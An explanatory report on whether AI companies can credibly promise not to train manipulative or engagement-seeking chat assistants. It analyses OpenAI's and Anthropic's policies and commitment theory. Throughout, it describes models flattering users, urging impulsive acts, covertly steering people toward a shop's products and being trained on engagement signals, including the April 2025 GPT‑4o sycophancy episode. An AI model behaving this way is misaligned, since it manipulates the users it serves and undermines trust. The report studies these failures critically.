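# Can AI developers credibly commit never to build manipulative model behaviours?

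## What manipulation, optimisation and credible commitment mean

Some AI companies say publicly that they do not train their chat assistants to hold people's attention, sell to them, or covertly influence them. People ask these assistants about health, money and relationships, and they cannot see how an answer was produced. Whether an outsider has good reason to believe the companies depends on exactly what they promise, how they build the product, and what would happen to them if they broke their word.

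Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why the company keeps advertising out of its assistant Claude, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would go through possible causes, such as stress, habits or the bedroom itself. One funded by advertising would also weigh the chance of a sale. The two aims will often coincide. A suggestion to try a heavier blanket, for example, may be good advice, but the user could not tell from the wording whether it was meant to help them sleep or to raise a blanket maker's revenue.

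Anthropic sells subscriptions and business contracts, so the example favours its own business model. But the difficulty applies to Anthropic too, because a subscription company also gains when customers keep coming back, and its users are no better able than other companies' users to tell what shaped a reply.

### Where influence can enter a chat model

To make a chat model, a developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The network absorbs much of what that writing contains, including sales copy. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer then fine-tunes it on examples. Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describing how it fine-tunes a base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans.

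The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scoring system is often a reward model, a second network trained on human ratings or user feedback to predict which answers people will prefer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* names the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as one source of this feedback.

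Two further stages shape what users see. The developer, or a business that builds on the model, can begin the conversation with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that the user often cannot read. Companies also run product experiments, giving different versions to different groups of live users and comparing the results. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's pre-release checks include experiments that measure engagement time and thumbs ratings among a small set of real users.

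The blanket recommendation could get into the sleep answer at any of these points. Pretraining text may contain thousands of bedding reviews whose authors earned a commission. The writers of fine-tuning examples may habitually name brands. Raters may like replies that end with a warm question, and the reward model will then favour answers that keep a tired user chatting past midnight. A retailer may put its product in the system prompt. A product team that ships whichever version produced longer sessions has selected for session length, even if no training run targeted it.

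These routes leave very different evidence. Anyone with access can read a line in a system prompt, but a preference that a reward model learned from many ratings may not be written down anywhere. Anthropic acknowledges that its understanding of how models turn the goals set for them into specific behaviours "is still developing".

### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

In this report, persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Covert influence hides its aim or sponsor from the person being influenced. Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a product to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits.

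The terms overlap, but their differences matter for a promise. A product recommendation with accurate reasons and an undisclosed sponsor is covert influence, even though it addresses the user's reasoning. An assistant that pleads with a lonely user not to log off is manipulating him without concealing anything. Engagement optimisation is something a company does, and a single conversation cannot establish whether it took place. It need not lead to manipulation, since people also return to things that are useful.

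Philosophers disagree about whether influence must be hidden to be manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, say that it must. They contrast two cases. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of a man who ought not to drink, and he gives in. In the second, friends of a similar man know that he worries about his weight, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he stays sober. On their account, only the second man was manipulated, even though he made the better choice, because he could not take his friends' plan into account when deciding. Influence can also be hidden because people don't know who is behind it. Everyone roughly understands why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings, but if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to put them there to move smokers on to drink, the influence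 would count as hidden.

The opposing view starts from guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that these tactics work in plain sight, and people ordinarily call them manipulative. The philosopher Joel Rudinow's definition covers them, since it includes influence that works by playing on a supposed weakness as well as by deception. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows he is being guilted is coerced if he cannot resist, and has merely acted on a bad reason if he can resist but gives in.

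That reply keeps their theory tidy but has a drawback. They apply the theory to Uber, which sent drivers who tried to log off messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!", and conclude that the practice was not manipulative because it was neither hidden nor much targeted. An auditor using their definition would probably have to pass the pleading assistant too, while one using a definition based only on exploited weakness might pass the sponsored blanket. It seems safer to treat manipulation and covert influence as separate faults and look for both. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman come close to this view in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), where they call covertness a good proxy for manipulation that fails in cases like the guilt trip.

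A second dispute is over whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues hold that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. It could well settle on tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would deny that this is manipulation; others would drop the intent requirement, or blame a designer who took too little care. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, take no position on what developers intended and define manipulative chatbot behaviour by its observable effect on users, because they think outsiders often cannot tell design from accident.

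Auditors need a definition of manipulation they can use while these disputes continue. Two people reading the same transcript have to reach the same verdict, and a developer accused of a breach should not be able to choose whichever theory clears it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one will do for regulation if it picks out the right targets. For a chat model, that definition could be a list of features a reader can identify in the transcript, such as induced guilt, false urgency, flattery in place of an answer, or an undisclosed sponsor. Such a list will misjudge some cases, but the developer can accept it in advance and others can apply it afterwards.

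### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it is either impossible or both detectable and damaging to whoever made it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains the logic with the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but he can change his incentives by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. He then only needs to show the seller the bet. However, the seller may pay the third party to release him, so a commitment of this kind is only as firm as the third party's unwillingness to release the person who made it.

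The same reasoning explains why companies benefit from being open to lawsuits. Schelling writes, "The right to be sued is the power to make a promise." Nobody lends to a borrower they cannot take to court. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his victim and a victim who would gladly promise silence. The bargain fails, even if the victim is sincere, because he has no way to bind himself to the promise.

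Reputation can serve as the stake, but only where others can observe both the promise and the outcome. If the parties cannot observe what they care about, Schelling notes, they may have to base the bargain on something they can observe, as when a firm pays a salesman by sales rather than effort. He also warns against vague terms. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The announcement was hard to believe because the agency had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A company's promise to put users' wellbeing ahead of engagement has the same weakness if the company never says how it measures either.

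Even a clear and sincere promise can fail with time. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) calls this problem the inconsistency of optimal plans. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will build no dams there. People would stay away if they believed it, but they can see that once houses stand there, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build houses, and the government then builds the dams. In the paper's two-period model, what people do in the first period (x₁) depends partly on the policy they expect in the second (π₂). The best plan accounts for the effect of π₂ on x₁. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so a policymaker who decides afresh ignores that effect and chooses differently.

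Kydland and Prescott attribute the result to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers weigh the effect of their policy on earlier expectations, and stress that short-sightedness is not the cause. The Nobel Prize's *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004) explains that the result arises even when policymakers want what the citizens want.

An AI developer might promise not to tune its model for engagement because the promise helps to win customers. Some years later, those customers keep their notes and confidences in the product and have built habits around it. The company no longer needs the promise to attract them, so a manager who reconsiders it, even one no less principled than the founder who made it, sees mostly the revenue the company gives up by keeping it.

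The analogy is imperfect. A company pursues its own profits, which makes its position harder than that of the well-meaning government in the model. But it also keeps needing new customers, and Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because the parties value future dealings. That protection works only if customers find out about a breach, and the man with the blanket would not. Binding oneself also has a drawback. According to the Nobel Prize account, fixed rules restrict policymakers when something unexpected happens, which is partly why later reforms gave monetary policy to independent central banks with a stated objective. Similarly, a developer that could not change a training objective would be unable to fix a bad one.

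### Four claims, and what "never" adds

Statements about manipulation tend to slide between four different claims:

- "We do not intend it."
- "We do not train for it."
- "The model does not do it."
- "People are not manipulated."

None of these guarantees the next, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim about intent concerns the people who run the company, and the evidence for it would be memos, product targets, minutes and testimony. It is the easiest of the four claims to make in good faith, but users learn the least from it, because a model can behave manipulatively even if the company did not intend it to. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT‑4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had not intended this. Lawyers have ways to deal with this problem. *Manipulation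 and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent to an AI system from its designers' aims, from the purpose of the product or, as in negligence, from effects that somebody should have foreseen.

"We do not train for it" is a claim about data, scoring and selection. Checking it requires seeing the fine-tuning examples, the raters' instructions, the reward model's training data, and the metrics used to decide that a version should ship. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings is training for approval, so it can truthfully deny that it trains for manipulation. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its rewards depend in some way on what people do.

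A model's propensity to manipulate is how often manipulative tactics appear in its output. Measuring it takes a large, representative sample of conversations, including long ones and ones that use businesses' actual system prompts. Such testing can put an upper limit on the rate but cannot show that it is zero. If testers read n independent, representative conversations and find no manipulation, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Finding none in ten thousand conversations would therefore be consistent with up to about 30,000 manipulative conversations a day in a service that handles a hundred million a day.

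The claim that people are not manipulated is about efficacy, or whether the tactics change what anyone believes or does. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept" for this reason. We can show that someone lied by examining only the speaker, but to show that he deceived somebody we must also examine the listener. Susser and colleagues consider evidence of this effect difficult and sometimes impossible to get, so they study manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

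Asking users is a poor substitute. Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. The participants readily noticed feigned authority and intrusions on privacy, but they often missed flattery, politeness and verbosity or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. A smaller group accepted or even preferred some replies that they had recognised as manipulative. The sample was small and the scenarios were staged, but the participants could compare two replies side by side, which is easier than judging a single reply alone.

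A promise of "never" can apply to the model's behaviour or to the company's conduct. Applied to the model's behaviour, it rules out even one manipulative conversation among billions, which no test could confirm and no developer could honestly guarantee. The company does control its own conduct, but a promise about that conduct also covers future models, managers and owners. Anthropic does not promise "never" on advertising, saying instead that it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit its decision. Records and tests can support a claim about an existing model, but nobody can inspect a model that has not been built. An outsider can only ask what would stop the company from changing its mind, or what it would lose by doing so.

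## What developers have promised and how they have revised their promises

AI companies have made promises about manipulation in blog posts, advertising policies, safety frameworks and documents that describe how a model should behave. OpenAI has published some of the most specific ones, and a single word can change much of what they mean.

### OpenAI on attention and advertising

In August 2025, about three months after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT‑4o, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). In it, OpenAI states its intent, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The next sentence, about measurement, is softer. OpenAI says that instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks, it cares "more" about whether people leave having done what they came for. The wording leaves open whether the company has stopped using time and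 clicks as measures or only ranks them lower.

In the same post, OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning often does show this, but people also return to things that flatter them, and a count of visits cannot distinguish the two reasons. OpenAI does not say in the post whether its teams also use this count to choose between versions of the model, which would be engagement optimisation.

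Other parts of the post are easier to check. OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and any user can see whether they appear. It also said that ChatGPT should help someone think through a question such as whether to leave a partner, rather than answer it for them, and anyone can test this by asking ChatGPT such a question. OpenAI closes the post by promising that its goal of helping people thrive, which nobody can measure, "won't change", and by warning that its approach "will keep evolving".

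OpenAI's wording became firmer when it prepared to sell advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published in January 2026, lists five principles, one of which includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This unqualified, present-tense claim about training and product selection is probably OpenAI's clearest sentence on the subject, but it covers only time. A company could keep to it while tuning for messages sent or return visits, and OpenAI had said five months earlier that it tracks return visits.

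Another principle, which OpenAI calls answer independence, is that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company did plan to use the current conversation to choose each ad, which would appear, labelled, below the answer. Users can check the label and the placement but not the independence. The principle could mean only that the model writes its answer without knowing which ad will appear beneath it, or, more broadly, that advertising revenue also plays no part in deciding which kinds of answer training rewards. OpenAI adds that it optimises answers for "what's most helpful to you", which suggests the broader reading, but it does not say how it measures helpfulness.

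In the same post, OpenAI says it expects that users will soon be able to see an ad and ask questions about the product before buying it. This would make the boundary between answers and ads harder to draw, because if ChatGPT replies, it is unclear whether the reply counts as one of "the answers ChatGPT gives you" or as part of the ad. The sleepless user from the earlier example would probably not face this problem during the test, because OpenAI excluded ads near health topics. But it stated that exclusion as a rule for the test, not as one of the five principles.

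Only one of OpenAI's advertising principles makes an explicit promise about the future. OpenAI says it will "always" offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid tier without them. When the test began, it also let free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. Anyone can easily check the promise against the price list, but it covers whether people see ads, not whether the model manipulates them.

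### The Model Spec

OpenAI makes its most detailed commitments in its *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 begins with what the company calls red-line principles, one of which is that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. This principle is mainly about misuse. It would oblige OpenAI to act against a propaganda outfit, for example, but it does not mention what OpenAI rewards in training. It is also unclear whether "targeted or scaled" limits "manipulation" or only "exclusion". If it limits both, the principle does not cover a single clumsy attempt to guilt-trip a user.

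The manipulation principle applies to every deployment of OpenAI's models. Further principles, including transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, apply only to products that OpenAI sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models, and organisations that buy ChatGPT for their staff, to follow these principles too, but does not require it. This permits instructions like those in one of the Spec's worked examples, where a shop called Acme tells the model not to bring up other stores and to steer customers who ask about them back to Acme's products. The Spec marks the reply that does so as correct.

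This is a mild case, because most people who open a shop's chatbot expect it to favour the shop. But the customer usually cannot read the instruction, and OpenAI notes that a developer's goals "may not align" with the user's. The same arrangement in an app that presents itself as a neutral adviser would be covert influence as this report defines it. OpenAI's other rules, such as those on honesty, might prevent it, depending on the instruction.

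The rule closest to a ban on selling is titled "No other objectives". The model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec, not others such as "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user on the free plan who is short of money, needs only coding hints and help with emails, and wonders about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may well be enough, and it breaks the rule if it urges the user to upgrade. The rule has "root" authority, the highest of the Spec's five levels, so users, business customers and even OpenAI's own system messages cannot override it.

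This is a strong rule for the model, but it is not a promise about training. If the reward model favours warm closing questions, people may chat for longer and more of them may subscribe. The assistant has no goal of raising revenue, so it has not obviously broken the rule, and OpenAI could describe its conduct accurately even if the outcome users feared came about. The rule also excludes upselling only for OpenAI and its rivals, not for other companies such as Acme.

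OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026), a later account of the Spec, describes a commitment that does concern training. It explains that some passages go beyond measurable behaviour to "training intent", and gives the section "No other objectives" as an example. It says the section contains commitments about OpenAI's intention to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In October 2025 the section had no such wording and did not mention time at all, so OpenAI must have added the commitment in the following five months.

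The addition closes part of the gap because it covers what OpenAI optimises for as well as the model's goals, but two of its words weaken it. "Intentions" limits the claim to what the company means to do, so an accidental result of training would not breach it. "Non-beneficial" requires someone to decide which hours were good for the user, and OpenAI does not say who decides or by what test. A manager who wanted longer sessions could argue that users were learning more. The January advertising principle contains neither word, so an outsider who wants to hold OpenAI to a commitment would do better to quote that principle.

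OpenAI describes a related commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT and its other consumer products "to intentionally compromise objectivity". This is unusually easy to check in principle, because an auditor could read the system messages. The commitment does not cover fine-tuning or the reward model, where a slant would be much harder to find.

### What the Spec does not claim

OpenAI says in the October 2025 version of the Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and gave several reasons in a March 2026 post. Training may lag behind a new rule, since the company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead. Training can also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it cannot cover every situation that arises among hundreds of millions of users. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently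 elsewhere. OpenAI released a set of compliance tests with the post.

These admissions are to the company's credit, and an outright claim of compliance would be less believable, but they make a breach harder to identify. When a user catches ChatGPT pushing a subscription, OpenAI might have broken its commitment or might not yet have trained the model to follow the rule, and the transcript looks the same in both cases. OpenAI says it treats accidental conflicts between training and the Spec as serious bugs, and resolves them by changing "either" the behaviour "or the Model Spec". This is sensible for most rules, because the rule itself may be wrong, but it also lets the company end a breach of its promise not to manipulate by rewriting the promise.

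OpenAI made its largest recent revision on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a document reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of its rules about style, added guidance on supporting people's own choices, and told the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear. OpenAI also repeated that its models do not yet fully reflect the text.

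In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions, found the red-line principles unchanged, and judged the two documents similar in philosophy and in practice. He also found that OpenAI had moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of the model's actions, from root level to a level that users can override. That rule has little to do with manipulation, and he reports an opinion that the change makes no practical difference. Still, it shows that a rule can stay in the document but have less authority. The unchanged red lines are not evidence that the time-on-site commitment is also unchanged, because it belongs to a different section. Anyone who relies on that commitment should cite it with a date and check it against the current text.

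OpenAI posts dated versions of its Model Spec and a log of changes, so people can check whether a promise has changed. They have to look for themselves, because OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would not publish a blog post for every update.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of advertising has three parts. Users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and Claude will not include "third-party product placements our users did not ask for". Users can confirm the first by looking at the product, but the other two are claims about how the model behaves and why. All three concern only outside companies, so Claude could talk someone into a more expensive Claude subscription without breaking any of them.

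Anthropic argues in its pledge to refuse ads that they would create an incentive to optimise for how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, and that neither necessarily shows that Claude has helped them. This is a more sceptical view of return visits than OpenAI's, but Anthropic gives it as a reason for refusing ads and does not say in the pledge that it leaves those measures out of its own training or product decisions. Anthropic also says in the pledge that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". That claim is stronger than anything in OpenAI's texts, and nobody outside the company could verify it.

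Shopping may test the pledge sooner than advertising does. Anthropic looks forward to Claude handling purchases and bookings from start to finish, on the principle that the user, not an advertiser, should start the interaction. A user who asks Claude to book a hotel has started the interaction, but the pledge leaves open whether Anthropic could take a commission from the hotel and whether a hotel that paid one would count as an advertiser.

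Anthropic promised to explain itself if it revisits its decision to keep ads out of Claude, but it did not commit to a notice period or specify whether the explanation would come before or after the change. The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about making Claude affordable to more people, the same reason OpenAI gave for introducing ads.

Anthropic sets out its rules for the model itself in Claude's constitution, which it says "guides how we train the model". The January 2026 version addresses manipulation more directly than OpenAI's red lines do. Under it, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would not be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign. Anthropic also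 writes in the constitution that it wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who adds something to their lives, and not out of compulsion.

Business customers can narrow what Claude does and give it a persona, but under Anthropic's constitution they may not direct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for instance through false urgency or threats. This gives ordinary users more explicit protection than OpenAI's Acme example does, although a shop's assistant built on Claude may also favour the shop. These rules describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialised one, and the company expects to revise it.

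### Google, Meta and xAI

In September 2025 Google DeepMind made a different kind of commitment by adding a level for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it looks for dangerous capabilities in new models. A model reaches the level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, probably causing severe harm on a large scale. The level depends on how effectively a model can influence people, and it does not commit Google to anything about how it trains its products. An assistant that flattered millions of users into slightly longer conversations might never come near the level.

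Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but has no threshold for manipulation. The risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control. It also sets an honesty standard that xAI's model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on a benchmark that pressures it to lie. Neither framework contains a commitment against training a model to hold attention, so outsiders cannot use these documents to hold the companies to one. The omission does not show that Meta or xAI trains models to do this.

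### How earlier promises have fared

The best systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from a study of their commitments to the White House. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed up to eight commitments, which covered matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

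Because the scores rest on public disclosure, a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies also have some reason not to disclose security work. The study therefore shows that after two years an outsider could not tell whether eleven companies had kept their word, not that they had broken it. None of the eight commitments was a promise not to manipulate users. Such a promise would be harder to score than most of them, because much of the evidence would be in training data and product metrics.

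OpenAI has also withdrawn a safeguard specific to persuasion. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored "high" after safeguards. In 2024 the company rated GPT‑4o a medium risk for persuasion. In April 2025 it rewrote the framework and removed persuasion from the tracked categories.

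OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the new framework's criteria well, because the framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would handle persuasion instead through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. There is a fair case for the change, since harm from persuasion tends to build up slowly across many conversations, and a single test before release may be a poor way to catch it. But the change replaced a rule that could stop a launch with the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes as a target, and it came in the same month that OpenAI released a version of GPT‑4o that flattered users.

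Anthropic's main revision was to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had committed the company not to train or release models beyond certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. The third version of the policy replaced that commitment in February 2026. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and that a company could not achieve some of the safeguards alone.

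The policy's thresholds covered weapons and automated AI research, not manipulation, so the revision did not change any promise Anthropic had made about influencing users. The revision is still relevant because the old commitment was about as firm as a voluntary promise can be, and it lasted only until keeping it looked likely to become burdensome. Kydland and Prescott's model predicts this pattern even if everyone involved was sincere in 2023.

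### The case for promises that can change

Developers have a serious argument for keeping their policies revisable. OpenAI points out that a written rule cannot anticipate every case, and compares the Spec to a constitution that needs later rulings to interpret it. Some rules also go out of date. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, and newer models learned to do this without the advice. OpenAI says public feedback has prompted many of its changes. A company that had frozen its policy in 2024 would now be following rules it knew were poor or, more likely, ignoring them without saying so. On this view, a revisable policy is more honest because it describes what the company is currently trying to do.

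OpenAI adds that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This is true of the text, and it is useful. Without the dated versions, nobody could have noticed that the rules did not mention time-on-site in October 2025 but did by March. It is less true of OpenAI's conduct, because the company could start choosing models by session length, and call the extra time beneficial, without editing the rules.

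The argument for keeping rules open to revision also suits some rules better than others. Nobody could have known in 2024 how a model should behave when it books a flight, and guidance on that has to develop with experience. A commitment not to reward a model for keeping people online depends less on such discoveries. A company may learn to measure engagement better, or find that a metric it trusted was a bad proxy, and it would then need to change its methods. But money is the most likely reason it would want to drop the commitment itself, and that is when users would want the promise to hold. So far, developers have mostly put both kinds of rule in the same documents, under the same right to amend.

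## How training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for

A company can also break a promise about manipulation without anyone deciding to. The scoring systems that guide training can only measure proxies for what the developer wants, such as thumbs-up ratings and return visits. If manipulative answers earn slightly more of either, training will make them more common.

### From a proxy to a behaviour

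Suppose the user who has trouble sleeping asks for help, and the model drafts 100 answers. The drafts differ in quality. They also differ in engagement pull, meaning how strongly they make him want to go on chatting, perhaps by flattering him or by ending with a question about his day. Nobody at the company is trying to increase pull. But the people whose ratings trained the reward model liked it a little, so each draft's score comes out as

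score = quality + w × engagement pull

where w is the weight that pull has ended up with. The system keeps the draft with the highest score, either to show to the user or as an example for further training. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling.

The effect is easy to calculate if quality and pull are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1+w²). The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51√(1+w²). Pull accounts for a share w²/(1+w²) of the variance in the scores and, on average, for the same share of the winning score. Dividing that contribution by w gives the winner's expected pull:

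2.51w/√(1+w²)

At w = 0.1, the winner's expected pull is about 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, higher than that of about 60 per cent of the drafts. At w = 0.5 it is 1.12, higher than about 87 per cent. The winner's expected quality is 2.51/√(1+w²), which falls from 2.51 at w = 0 to 2.50 at w = 0.1 and 2.24 at w = 0.5. A team that measured only quality would see a large improvement from the selection and almost no sign of the increase in pull.

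The example is simplified in several ways. Real training repeats the selection many times, and each round's winners shape the next round's drafts, so small shifts can add up. Real scores do not follow neat bell curves, and a few drafts with extreme scores can dominate the result. Quality and pull are also probably not independent. If their correlation is just 0.1, good answers are slightly more engaging, so choosing on quality alone also gives the winner a pull of 0.25, which may be harmless. Finally, the example gives every user the same w, although some people reward flattery far more than others.

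Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result that does not assume bell curves. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) When a system keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, the change in how often a behaviour appears equals N times the covariance between that behaviour and Uᴺ⁻¹, where U is the fraction of the model's possible answers that score no higher than the given answer. When N is large, Uᴺ⁻¹ is close to zero for all but the top-scoring answers, so a behaviour becomes more common if it is overrepresented among them. They also derived a similar formula for reinforcement learning, and showed that the effect almost vanishes if the original model hardly ever shows the behaviour, because there is then little to select.

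To see how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of drafts made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Optimisation therefore increases sycophancy only where the reward already favours it.

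The preference comes from human raters, who may choose the reply that feels more supportive or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people tend to agree with themselves. In a chat app, the person who clicks the thumbs-up nearly always wrote the prompt.

### Rewards from live users

Some developers have rewarded engagement on purpose. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained there on signals such as whether the user wrote back. In the simplest version, every reply counted as engaging except the last one in a conversation. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the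 one with the highest predicted engagement. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and raised retention by more than 30 per cent. With these labels, a plea not to leave would count as a success whenever the user answered it, even if nobody at the company had thought of pleading.

Meta's experiment was closer to the training of a general assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. They chose hearts partly because hearts tracked retention. New users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. The researchers then trained three versions of a model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and changing only the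 weight on hearts (0 for the baseline, 0.1 and 0.3 for the others). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the two versions trained on hearts received 9.7 and 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline. Their helpfulness scores fell by about 4 and 16 per cent.

Training also made the model say goodbye too often, which nobody had wanted. Meta had chosen hearts as a training signal partly because they tracked retention, but users often give one as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 and 2.8 per cent, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing.

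Repeated goodbyes are harmless, but they show how poorly a developer can predict behaviour from a metric's name. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a model that tells people what they like to hear could do more damage.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its flattering update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the best-of-100 example, w rises if someone puts more weight on pull or reduces the weight on quality,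 and OpenAI's account suggests that the update did both.

The checks before release did not stop it. The model did well on OpenAI's automated behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an experiment seemed to like it. Such experiments included thumbs ratings among their measures, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the same signal that had trained it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

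OpenAI completed the release on Friday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Both post-mortems are OpenAI's own account, and the company calls its diagnosis an early assessment. Outsiders cannot check the diagnosis without seeing the reward signals and their weights, though it fits the mechanism well. In the first post-mortem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That is probably an improvement, but long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, and someone who has come to depend on a flattering assistant may report being very satisfied.

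*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users thought the flattery was a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, while users named RLHF as the main cause in only about 0.05 per cent of the discussion. If OpenAI's account is right, those who suspected a business decision were wrong about the motive, but they had no way to tell from their conversations.

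### Learning to target vulnerable users

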